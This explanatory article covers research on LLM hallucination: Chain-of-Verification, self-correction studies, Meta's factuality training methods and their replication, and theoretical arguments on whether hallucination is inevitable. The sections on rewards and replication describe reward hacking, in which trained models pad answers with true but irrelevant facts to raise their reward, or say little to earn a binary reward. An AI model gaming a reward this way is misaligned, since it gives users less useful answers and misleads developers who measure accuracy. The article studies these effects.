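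The factored variant of Chain-of-Verification resembles the honesty benchmark MASK, which establishes a model's belief by asking it a plain question in a fresh conversation. The factored variant checks a draft in almost the same way. The revised text then agrees better with what the model says when asked directly, but the model's belief may still be wrong.

### What it costs and what it cannot fix

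If the model thinks Bloomberg was born in New York, it will answer "New York" to the verification question too, and the check will seem to confirm the error. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own knowledge limits the method and suggest adding a search tool. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which combines the method with document search, makes the same criticism about engineering, where a model needs detailed, frequently updated information.

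Checking also takes much more computation. Factor and revise uses one prompt for the draft, one for each sentence to plan the questions, and two for each fact, one to answer the question and one to compare the result. A biography with eight sentences and sixteen facts would take 41 prompts instead of one. Many of them can run at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The tests covered only plainly stated factual errors, not faulty reasoning.

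### Can a model correct itself without outside help?

A month after Meta released the method, a team led from Google DeepMind published an apparently contrary result. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer for problems and answer again. After two rounds, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4 and from 62.0% to 36.5% for Llama 2 70B Chat. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

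Earlier studies reported gains from this kind of self-correction, but some stopped the process as soon as the model reached the right answer, which requires knowing that answer in advance. GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7% when the process was stopped this way. Without that help, the models could not reliably judge whether their reasoning was correct, and being told to look for problems may have led them to abandon correct answers.

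Chain-of-Verification avoids part of this trap by asking the model factual questions, such as where Clinton was born, rather than whether its answer is wrong. It also depends on the answer being divisible into claims that are easier to check than the whole was to write. Lists and biographies can be divided this way, but many mathematics problems can't, because checking a step often means solving it again. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of the field, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks, but says they can do so when an answer can be divided into parts or when they have reliable outside feedback.

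Both results can therefore be right. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) helps explain why by separating three abilities: noticing that there is an error, finding where it is, and fixing it. Verification questions help with the first two because each question is about one claim. They help with fixing the error only if the model has the right fact.

Huang and colleagues raise another objection that does apply to Meta's method. Using several prompts should beat using one, so the fair comparison is with another method that uses the same number of prompts. In their test with GPT-3.5, a debate among copies of the model scored 83.0%, while a majority vote scored 88.2%, with both methods using nine answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that their method beat other multi-prompt ways of catching hallucinations, but they did not test it against a vote.

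### How it performs on newer models

Meta researchers Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) reported less favourable results in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*. They applied factor and revise to a version of Llama 3.1 trained to follow instructions. They scored the answers with VeriScore, which checks claims against Google search results and, unlike FActScore, penalises answers that contain too few facts. A biography needed 43 supported claims for full recall. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, on four sets of prompts that call for long factual answers.

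| Model and method | LongFact | FAVA | AlpacaFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 |
| 70B with Chain-of-Verification | 63.8 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 37.7 |
| 70B with Chain-of-Verification and search | 67.4 | 52.6 | 64.0 | 38.2 |
| 70B with retrieved passages only | 72.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 63.1 | 51.0 | 65.3 | 28.9 |
| 8B with Chain-of-Verification | 44.1 | 38.7 | 51.3 | 25.1 |

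The larger model improved slightly on biographies and did worse on the rest, while the smaller one did much worse on everything. The revised answers were precise but short. Putting relevant passages in the prompt worked better than self-questioning. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Chain-of-Verification, because Chen and colleagues were proposing a rival method and tested Chain-of-Verification with code adapted from an outside developer. They also asked the models for as many specific details as possible, so deleting details hurt the scores. Even so, much of the advantage seen in 2023 seems to depend on a measure that does not penalise brevity.

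Results on reasoning tasks are more favourable. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) averaged the method's effect over several models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o. Accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points on three sets of mathematics problems and by 4 points on programming, but fell by 1.4 points on common-sense questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy doubled from 18.6% to 37.4%. This gain needs caution because GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing should score 25%, and a lower starting score suggests either a poor first prompt or questions without the options.

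Their transcripts also show how verification questions can fail in mathematics. In one problem, a cake costs 6 euros and a student has a five-dollar bill. The model generated a question about whether the cake really cost 6 euros, then answered that it could not tell without more context, because the problem had been hidden along with the draft. The final answer was still right, but the check had not contributed to it.

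Tie and colleagues also tested the method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over three hard sets of questions, it corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. If those rates held elsewhere, the method would help only a model that was right less than about 84% of the time, because above that point it would introduce more errors than it fixed. That is a reason to expect less from it as models improve.

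Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, already do some of this checking. In the benchmark, they gained little from added self-correction and took longer. However, this conclusion covers several methods together and rests largely on DeepSeek V3, a general model that Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model. Alibaba's QwQ 32B, a dedicated reasoning model, did improve on most of the tests. The newest models in the study, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, date from early 2025.

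Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* that Chain-of-Verification made most models' programs and stories slightly more varied, but they did not measure whether it reduced hallucination.

Researchers still compare new methods with Chain-of-Verification, and they have kept its main lesson, that a model should check its answer without seeing its draft. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses the factored variant because it stops a model from repeating its original reasoning. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) moves the checking into training, so that the model learns to question a claim without a chain of extra prompts. It reports fewer wrong answers with little loss of right ones, whereas the methods it is compared with cut errors mainly by making the model abstain.

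## Can a model be trained to say only what it knows?

Chain-of-Verification prompts a model to check what it has written, without changing the model itself. A developer can also try to train a model to make fewer false statements. Meta's researchers have published several ways of doing this since 2024, and the methods worked in their own tests. One method cut the share of false or unsupported claims in a small Llama model's long answers from 55% to 32%. A team that rebuilt two of the methods in October 2026 found much smaller gains and showed that the training can reward true statements that do not answer the question.

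### How ordinary post-training adds false statements

Post-training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers, often written by people. In the preference stage, it learns to produce answers that human raters or another model score highly. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how this training affected Llama 2 70B's biographies of 183 people. The table shows the average number of true and false facts per biography. The last two rows are for the model trained with their own method, also called FLAME, and for Meta's released chatbot.

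| Llama 2 70B | True facts | False facts | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training, with examples in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 |
| After fine-tuning on human-written answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| After the preference stage as well | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |
| FLAME, both stages | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2 |

Ordinary post-training added about nine true facts and more than twenty false ones to each biography. Lin and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo, Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, offer two explanations.

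One difficulty is that the human-written answers used in training contain facts the model has never learned. Suppose a writer is asked about an obscure chemist and gives her birthplace and year of birth. If the model has learned nothing about her, this example trains it to state a birthplace and a year whether or not it has learned them.

A smaller experiment supports this. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies, using 500 people as examples. One version learned from biographies the model had written itself, and the other from much more accurate ones it had written with the help of a document search. The second version had a slightly lower FActScore, 35.7 against 37.9. In the preference stage, training the model to prefer the search-assisted biographies over its own lowered its score to 23.5. When both the preferred and rejected biographies were its own, ranked by FActScore,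 it scored 41.6.

The other explanation is that judges tend to prefer long, detailed answers. The preference stage made Llama 2 70B's biographies about a fifth longer, and the added detail was mostly wrong.

### How FLAME avoids teaching unfamiliar facts

FLAME, short for factuality-aware alignment, changes both stages.

1. **Sort the instructions.** A model decides which ones need a factual answer. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" does, but a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not.
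2. **Choose the examples to imitate.** For the story, the model learns from a human-written answer. For the history of coffee, it learns from answers that it wrote itself before any fine-tuning, so the training adds no facts from outside.
3. **Score new answers twice.** The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each new instruction. One score measures how well an answer follows the instruction. The other, for factual instructions only, is the share of its facts that retrieved documents support.
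4. **Train on pairs.** For each factual instruction, the answers with the highest and lowest factual scores become a preferred and a rejected example. The researchers drop the pair if the two answers differ too much in helpfulness. They then mix these pairs with ordinary ones that reward following instructions.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely.

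FLAME raised Llama 2 70B's score on biographies from 42.3 to 47.9, and made similar gains on two sets of general factual questions. FLAME's answers seemed just as helpful as those of the ordinarily trained model, since OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo judged them better 51.2% of the time. Much of the benefit came from obscure subjects. For example, the ordinary model wrote a detailed biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew with many errors, while FLAME wrote a shorter one.

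More than half the facts in FLAME's biographies were still false. The model's own answers include its mistakes, so they are a poor guide to what it knows. Training on those answers avoids introducing unfamiliar facts, but it also gives the model wrong answers to imitate.

### How Meta taught Llama 3 to refuse

Meta looked for questions that Llama 3 reliably got wrong and trained the model to decline them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the models, calls this "knowledge probing". The method follows the principle that post-training should teach a model to recognise what it knows rather than add new knowledge.

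Suppose the text on which Llama 3 learned to predict words included an article about a lighthouse and its architect. Llama 3 is given that passage and writes a question about it, such as "Who designed the lighthouse?" It then answers the question several times without the passage. Next, it compares each answer with the passage and rates how informative the answer is. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, for example because they keep naming other architects, Llama 3 writes a refusal, and the model is trained to give that refusal as its answer.

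Repeated sampling helps show whether the model has a stable answer, as it does in MASK. But Llama 3 writes, answers and marks the questions itself, so an error in its judgement can affect every step. The passage may also be wrong. Meta acknowledges that the text Llama 3 first learned from is not always accurate or consistent, and says it added a small set of human-labelled examples on sensitive topics where false statements are common. The paper does not report how much knowledge probing alone reduced false answers.

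Later tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model in the same family, give some idea of the result. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short, difficult factual questions, the model declined 812, answered 34 correctly and got 154 wrong. Declining avoided hundreds of guesses, but fewer than one in five of the answers it did give was right. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, the same model declined only 11% and got more than half of the rest wrong. Those misconceptions are common in the text that models learn from, so a model is less likely to be unsure about them.

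### What a model should be expected to know

To test whether a model says only what it knows, researchers need some idea of what it had the chance to learn. *HalluLens* (2025), a Meta benchmark by Bang, Ji and colleagues, uses Wikipedia because nearly every developer trains on it.

The benchmark separates two types of hallucination. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts, or is not supported by, material the user supplied, such as a clause that a model adds when summarising a contract. An *extrinsic* hallucination is not supported by the model's training text. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes the Wikipedia rule as a documented approximation of what a model was trained on, because outsiders rarely have access to the training text.

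HalluLens has three tests for extrinsic hallucination. *PreciseWikiQA* consists of short questions drawn from Wikipedia, *LongWiki* requires long answers, and *NonExistentRefusal* covers things that do not exist, about which a model should say it has no information. The benchmark generates new questions as needed, so developers cannot train on the answers. Bang and colleagues rate the two Wikipedia tests as hard even for Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and *NonExistentRefusal* as moderately hard.

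This definition separates hallucination from factuality. A model that repeats a myth from its training text, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, is wrong but not hallucinating. The training methods that Meta published next check answers against web searches, so they would mark the myth as an error.

### Rewarding true statements directly

FLAME builds its pairs of answers once, before the preference stage begins. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and each one receives a reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to long factual answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

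The researchers, nearly all at FAIR, had noticed that reasoning models made more factual errors than ordinary ones. Web search results supported an average of 55.0% of the claims in DeepSeek V3's answers across six sets of questions, against 44.7% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The figure was 51.4% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B and 38.3% for its reasoning model, QwQ 32B. The researchers suspected that developers had trained the reasoning models mainly on mathematics and programming, where accuracy about the wider world hardly matters.

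They started from Llama 3.1 8B and used Llama 4 to write 7,000 questions like those that real users ask. They first fine-tuned the model on its own most accurate answers to 3,000 of these, each with a chain of reasoning before it. In the reinforcement stage, the model wrote four answers to each remaining question, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. An answer in the wrong format received −1. For every other answer the reward was:

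reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

T is the number of checkable claims in the answer, and F is the number of those that web search supports. The first term is close to the answer's precision. The second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance, which Llama 3.1 8B judges by comparing the answer with one from the original model. λ and μ weight the last two terms. The team used VeriScore to count claims and rewrote its code to cut the time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds.

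The relevance term was meant to stop the model from earning reward with correct but irrelevant facts. Early in the project, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The next table shows the results for different versions of the reward, averaged over the six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

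| Reward | Supported claims (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
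| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision and detail produced the best factual scores but the least useful answers. For their main model, the researchers rewarded precision and relevance instead (λ = 0, μ = 0.1). That model made half as many unsupported claims per answer and slightly more supported ones. A version trained with DPO was almost as accurate, at 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time.

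These results depend on automatic checks, because the team did not pay people to verify the answers. They cite an estimate that human checking costs about $4 per long answer. Training and final scoring used different models, which reduces the risk that the trained model had only learned to satisfy one checker, but both used VeriScore's method of counting claims.

### A reward that is all or nothing

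Two months later, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simpler reward. The paper lists affiliations with the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon, not Meta, but its main comparison is with the FAIR reward. Its "binary retrieval-augmented reward" is 1 if a checking model finds nothing in the answer that contradicts a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise.

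Suppose an answer makes ten claims, eight true and two false. The next table compares the first term of the FAIR reward, F / (T + 1), with the binary reward, assuming both checkers judge every claim correctly.

| Answer | True claims | False claims | Graded reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 2 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Ten easy true facts added | 18 | 2 | 0.86 | 0 |
| False claims removed | 8 | 0 | 0.89 | 1 |
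| False claims removed, ten easy facts added | 18 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the graded reward, the ten easy facts add 0.13 without correcting either mistake. The FAIR model could earn only 0.1 for relevance, so padding could raise its total reward even if the judge gave the answer a low relevance score. Padding adds nothing under the binary reward, and every extra sentence is another chance of a contradiction.

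The last row shows the weakness of the binary reward, which a model can earn in full by saying very little. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that training could push the model towards short, uninformative answers, so they added a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. Answers became too brief when the penalty was weak, and tripling it solved the problem. The reward also depends only on whether an answer contradicts the retrieved pages, so a model loses no marks for inventing a detail if none of those pages mentions the subject.

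The group trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the larger one, Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, while training with the VeriScore reward lowered it to 40.6%. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

The gap between the two rewards was wider on short questions, where the model could answer "I don't know". Its average rate of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, while VeriScore reduced it to 42.3%. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things, some well known and some obscure, the model declined to answer 55% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

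When the researchers told the model to guess every time, it got 20.6% of the PopQA questions right, about the same as before training, so it had not lost the answers. When it was allowed to decline, it got about 18% of all the questions right. If its guesses were the same in both tests, it could have correctly answered only about one in twenty of the questions it declined. This is the closest any published result comes to a model saying only what it knows, though the model was still wrong on more than half the PopQA questions it chose to answer.

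The model also kept its other skills. Its average on ten tests of instruction-following, knowledge, reasoning and programming was 62.2, compared with 61.6 before training and 59.6 after VeriScore training. On AlpacaEval, which measures the quality of a model's general answers, VeriScore training cut the score from 54.7 to 42.2, while binary training left it at 53.9. The comparison favours the binary method in two ways. The researchers stopped training if any of the ten scores dropped by more than 10%, so they used the tests to choose the model as well as to judge it. They also seem to have used VeriScore without the relevance term, which the FAIR team had already found to be necessary.

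Making a reward binary is not enough to prevent padding. When the group turned VeriScore into a pass/fail reward with a threshold of 0.5, answer quality still suffered. They credit their result to judging each answer as a whole, with no partial credit. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a later paper on long factual answers, uses the graded and binary rewards as its two baselines.

### What happened when outsiders repeated the work

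Amatya and colleagues, who work in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, rebuilt five published methods for making models more factual, including FLAME and the FAIR reward but not the binary reward. They could not fully reproduce any of the five. When they trained all five on Llama 3.1 8B and scored them the same way, none improved substantially on the original model.

FLAME did best in an attempt to repeat the original experiment on Llama 2 70B. It beat ordinary training by 2.6 points on biographies, about half the published gain. But a judge preferred its answers 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original, so the results did not support the claim that FLAME improves accuracy without making answers less helpful. The replication used substitutes for the models that scored FLAME's answers, which Meta had not released, and for the original judge, which was no longer available. Either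 substitution may explain part of the difference.

Amatya and colleagues could run only 400 training steps with the FAIR reward, 11% of the original number, so their test of it was much weaker. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21 in the FAIR paper, but this is little evidence of what the full training would do. The difference in the first stage, before any reinforcement learning, is harder to explain. In the FAIR paper, fine-tuning on 3,000 selected answers raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%. Amatya and colleagues used the same released data and found almost no change, from 35.1% to 35.3%. They trained and checked the model differently, and their original model scored much higher, so the cause is unclear.

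They did confirm the padding problem. Under the FAIR reward, biographies with more true but irrelevant claims received higher rewards, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained at least one such claim. The relevance term made little difference in their short run. VeriScore, which researchers also use to judge the finished models, gives credit for the same irrelevant claims. When the team removed these claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every model that wrote long answers.

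The checker also marks too many true claims as unsupported. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, VeriScore had correctly judged 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia page instead of web search lowered precision by about twenty points and changed the ranking of the methods. A gain of a few points on such a measure is therefore weak evidence that a model has become more truthful, but the 23-point gain in the FAIR paper is harder to dismiss.

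### What reached Meta's products

Of these methods, Meta describes only knowledge probing as part of a released model's training. FLAME and the FAIR reward were experiments on existing Llama models, and neither paper claims that Meta used the method in a product.

Meta promises a preparedness report with each major release of its newer Muse models. The report must cover risks, test results, safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. It must also describe any bad behaviour that post-training has encouraged, such as reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, for example by padding an answer with irrelevant facts. But Meta's framework does not require the company to explain how it trained a model to be accurate, and it allows trade secrets to be redacted. Muse Spark's high score on MASK does not make up for the missing explanation,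 because the test's honesty score does not depend on whether the model's beliefs are true.

Meta reorganised its research during the same period, making FAIR part of Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In October, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told staff that the company would cut about 600 jobs in the division, including some at FAIR. Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder, announced his departure within weeks. The Information reported that Meta had also begun requiring extra review before FAIR researchers could publish.

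Meta continued to publish work on factuality. The FAIR paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, and its July 2026 version still lists all but one author at FAIR. The team released its training code, its data and the faster version of VeriScore, so Amatya and colleagues could test the reward against its published description. They could not do this for FLAME because Meta had released no code for it.

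## Are models that write one word at a time bound to make things up?

Meta's training methods reduced false statements but did not eliminate them. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, argued that no training could remove such errors, because a model that writes one token at a time will eventually make a mistake it cannot undo. His arithmetic is right, but its assumptions often fail, especially when a model can check its work. Other researchers have proved that some hallucination is unavoidable under particular conditions, but most of those proofs no longer apply once a model may answer "I don't know".

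### How small errors add up

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, put the argument forward in 2023. Imagine the correct answers to a question as paths through a branching tree, with a new fork at every token. LeCun uses *e* for the probability that the next token leaves the tree. If an answer has *n* tokens, the probability that all of it is correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

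If e is 0.001, the model goes wrong on one token in a thousand. An answer of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) then stays correct with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The table gives the result for other lengths and error rates.

| Length of answer | e = 0.01 | e = 0.001 | e = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 tokens | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

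Cutting e to a tenth lets the model write ten times as much at the same odds. LeCun accepted that training could shrink e but said it could never make it zero, and concluded that the solution was a fluent model that does not write token by token. He was still arguing this in September 2025 at a New York University seminar, where he said that large language models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc.", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

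Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the formula assumes e is the same for every token, errors are independent of one another, and the model can never recover from an error. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* Fridman suggested that a model trained on mostly true text might drift back towards the truth.

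### Does every token carry the same risk?

In the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", a model is much more likely to get "Warsaw" wrong than "was". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a model of errors on this difference. They divide an answer into *k* key tokens, such as names and logical turning points, and the remaining tokens, which grammar and context make easy to predict:

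P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and non-key tokens. Key tokens make up about 5% to 10% of a text, according to the studies reviewed.

A long answer can still be likely to contain an error when most of the risk falls on a small share of its tokens. Suppose 90 of 1,000 tokens are key and go wrong 1% of the time, while the others go wrong 0.01% of the time. The chance of a fully correct answer is still 37%, because the average risk per token is still about 0.1%. Unequal risk helps only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If it stopped at 90, and the risk on all the other tokens fell to zero, an answer of any greater length would have about a 40% chance of being fully correct.

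Arbuzov and colleagues think the number of key tokens grows slowly, but they have not shown it. They describe their paper as a synthesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured all three quantities on one test. One of their main sources found that about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text were key. If that share stays the same as a text gets longer, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially.

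The type of text probably matters, because a long argument may depend on a handful of decisions, while a biography introduces a new date or place in almost every sentence. If a biography makes 40 claims and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that all 40 are right is 67%. LeCun's formula therefore describes long factual answers quite well once n counts claims instead of tokens. But this has nothing to do with writing one word at a time, since a human biographer with the same error rate would have the same chance of getting every claim right.

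### Are errors independent?

Errors tend to come in groups. Arbuzov and colleagues describe how a model that gets a key token wrong goes on to write text that fits the mistake. Meta's Chain-of-Verification tests are consistent with this, because models corrected their drafts better when they checked the facts without seeing the draft.

When a model's mistakes come in groups, more of its answers have no mistakes than if it made the same number independently. Suppose a model makes one mistake per 1,000 tokens on average. If the mistakes are independent, 37% of its 1,000-token answers contain none. If they come in groups of five, about 82% contain none, though the remaining answers are much worse.

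In other measurements, errors build up faster than the formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models repetitive tasks in which every step had one right answer. Accuracy dropped sharply, typically after 10 to 300 items, although the models could take in around 100,000 tokens or more. The paper attributes the drop to errors at each position affecting the others, but presents this as a model that fits the data, not one derived from how language models work.

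During training, a model predicts the next token of text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue text that it wrote itself, mistakes included. Researchers call this difference *exposure bias*, and *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that it makes errors accumulate. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error per token but only 0.40 with the accumulated error, so a developer who relied on it would miss most of the problem. The paper suggests that accumulation may explain why GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, tended to repeat itself in longer passages.

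### Can a model recover from a mistake?

Miranda proposes replacing the third assumption with a model that has two states, on track and off track. At each step, a model that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and a model that is off track recovers with probability *c*. Let *p* be the share of time it spends off track in the long run. The rate of going wrong must then equal the rate of recovery:

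e × (1 − p) = c × p, so p = e / (e + c)

If the model never recovers, c is zero and p is 1, as LeCun's argument implies. Even a small chance of recovery changes the result. The table keeps e at 0.001.

| Chance of recovery per token (c) | Long-run share of time off track |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 91% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 1% |

Even if a model recovers from its mistakes, the probability that the text contains at least one is still 63% after 1,000 tokens. How much that matters depends on the task. A model that corrects a wrong step while solving a mathematics problem can still reach the right answer. But if it gives a false birthplace in a biography, the reader has been told something false even if the rest is accurate.

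A model also needs some way to notice its mistake. In mathematics this can be Lean, a program that checks formal proofs and rejects an invalid step so that the model can try another. Miranda therefore proposes that researchers compare models with and without such a checker before they abandon the token-by-token design, but he reports no results.

Checking without outside help works less well. If Chain-of-Verification kept correcting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and spoiling its right ones at the rates Tie and colleagues measured, the model's error rate would settle at about 16% by the same formula.

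### Longer tasks and remembered facts

By 2026, models were completing tasks far longer than a simple reading of LeCun's argument would suggest. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures task length by how long a skilled person needs, and estimates the length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the longest its tasks can reliably measure.

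That is at least a 270-fold increase. If the number of tokens had grown in proportion and the models had never recovered from an error, e would have had to fall by the same factor in about three years. Some of the gain probably came from lower error rates and some from recovery, since a model writing software can run its program, read the error message and try again.

These results do not show that models have become much better at remembering facts. A program with a bug often crashes, but a model that invents a chemist's birthday gets no sign of the error unless it looks the date up, so c may be close to zero.

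### Is token-by-token writing the cause?

A more basic objection to blaming the format is that any probability distribution over whole documents can also be expressed one token at a time, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The probability of a text equals the probability of its first token, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A perfect model of true text could therefore write it token by token without making a mistake. Kalai and colleagues compare this with human speech, which also comes out one word at a time.

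The equivalence does not account for limits on computation. A real model might begin "The three chemists born in this village were" without having worked out whether there were three, and then have to supply names. Writing token by token can make such errors more likely. But a different way of writing will not supply a fact that was missing from the training text.

### Facts that appear only once

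Kalai and Vempala proved that a certain type of model must invent facts at a certain rate, even if every statement in its training text is true. Their proof uses an idea from the statistics of sampling. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird she records belongs to a new species is about 20%.

The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, then about 20% of the birthday statements in similar new text will give birthdays the model has not seen. A model that has learned to imitate the text will make such statements about as often. No rule predicts a person's birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of these statements will be false. The hallucination rate is therefore at least about 20%, minus small correction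 terms.

The proof applies to arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. It does not show that a model must make mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules, or invent the titles of well-known books, which appear many times in the training text. The proof also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that the frequencies in its output match those in the text it learned from. This is different from the calibration of a model's stated confidence.

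A model can escape the result by abstaining. People who write about birthdays usually give a date, so a model that says "I don't know" whenever it hasn't seen the date no longer matches their text. Kalai and Vempala stress that their proof does not make hallucination inevitable, since post-training can reduce it while making the model less calibrated in this sense. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that respond to questions and whose training text includes some answers of "I don't know". The lower limit still holds for a model that has only learned to predict text, but it does not apply to all models. The paper gives the example of a program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

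### Tests that make guessing pay

Even if models can abstain, they rarely do. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers blame the scoring of most tests, which favours guessing. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

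A different scoring rule would change these incentives. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating in each question how confident the model needs to be to answer. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises a model's expected score only if the guess is more than 90% likely to be right.

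### What computability theory rules out

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much broader claim, that every language model must hallucinate whatever its design or training. Their proof relies on a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. With only three models and three questions, one could take the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second and the third model's answer to the third, then define the truth so that all three answers are wrong. Xu and colleagues do the same for an endless list of models and show that each one can be made to go wrong on infinitely many questions.

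The proof is sound, but it shows little about chatbots. It uses a set of truths constructed to contradict the models, but real facts about birthdays or court rulings were not chosen to do that. It also counts any output other than the single correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know".

Even infinitely many mistakes could be rare in practice. There are infinitely many possible questions longer than a million words, but people almost never ask them, so a model that got them all wrong would affect almost nobody. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the computability result but argues that the probability of hallucination can be made negligibly small.

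*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines what limits remain when a system may abstain. A system that always abstains is never wrong, so the limit is on how many questions a system can answer. Any computer program that always gives a reply, when asked to answer yes to statements the axioms of arithmetic can prove and no to those they can disprove, must get some wrong or abstain on some. The limit disappears in simpler areas, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, and the result does not estimate how often a real model will be wrong.

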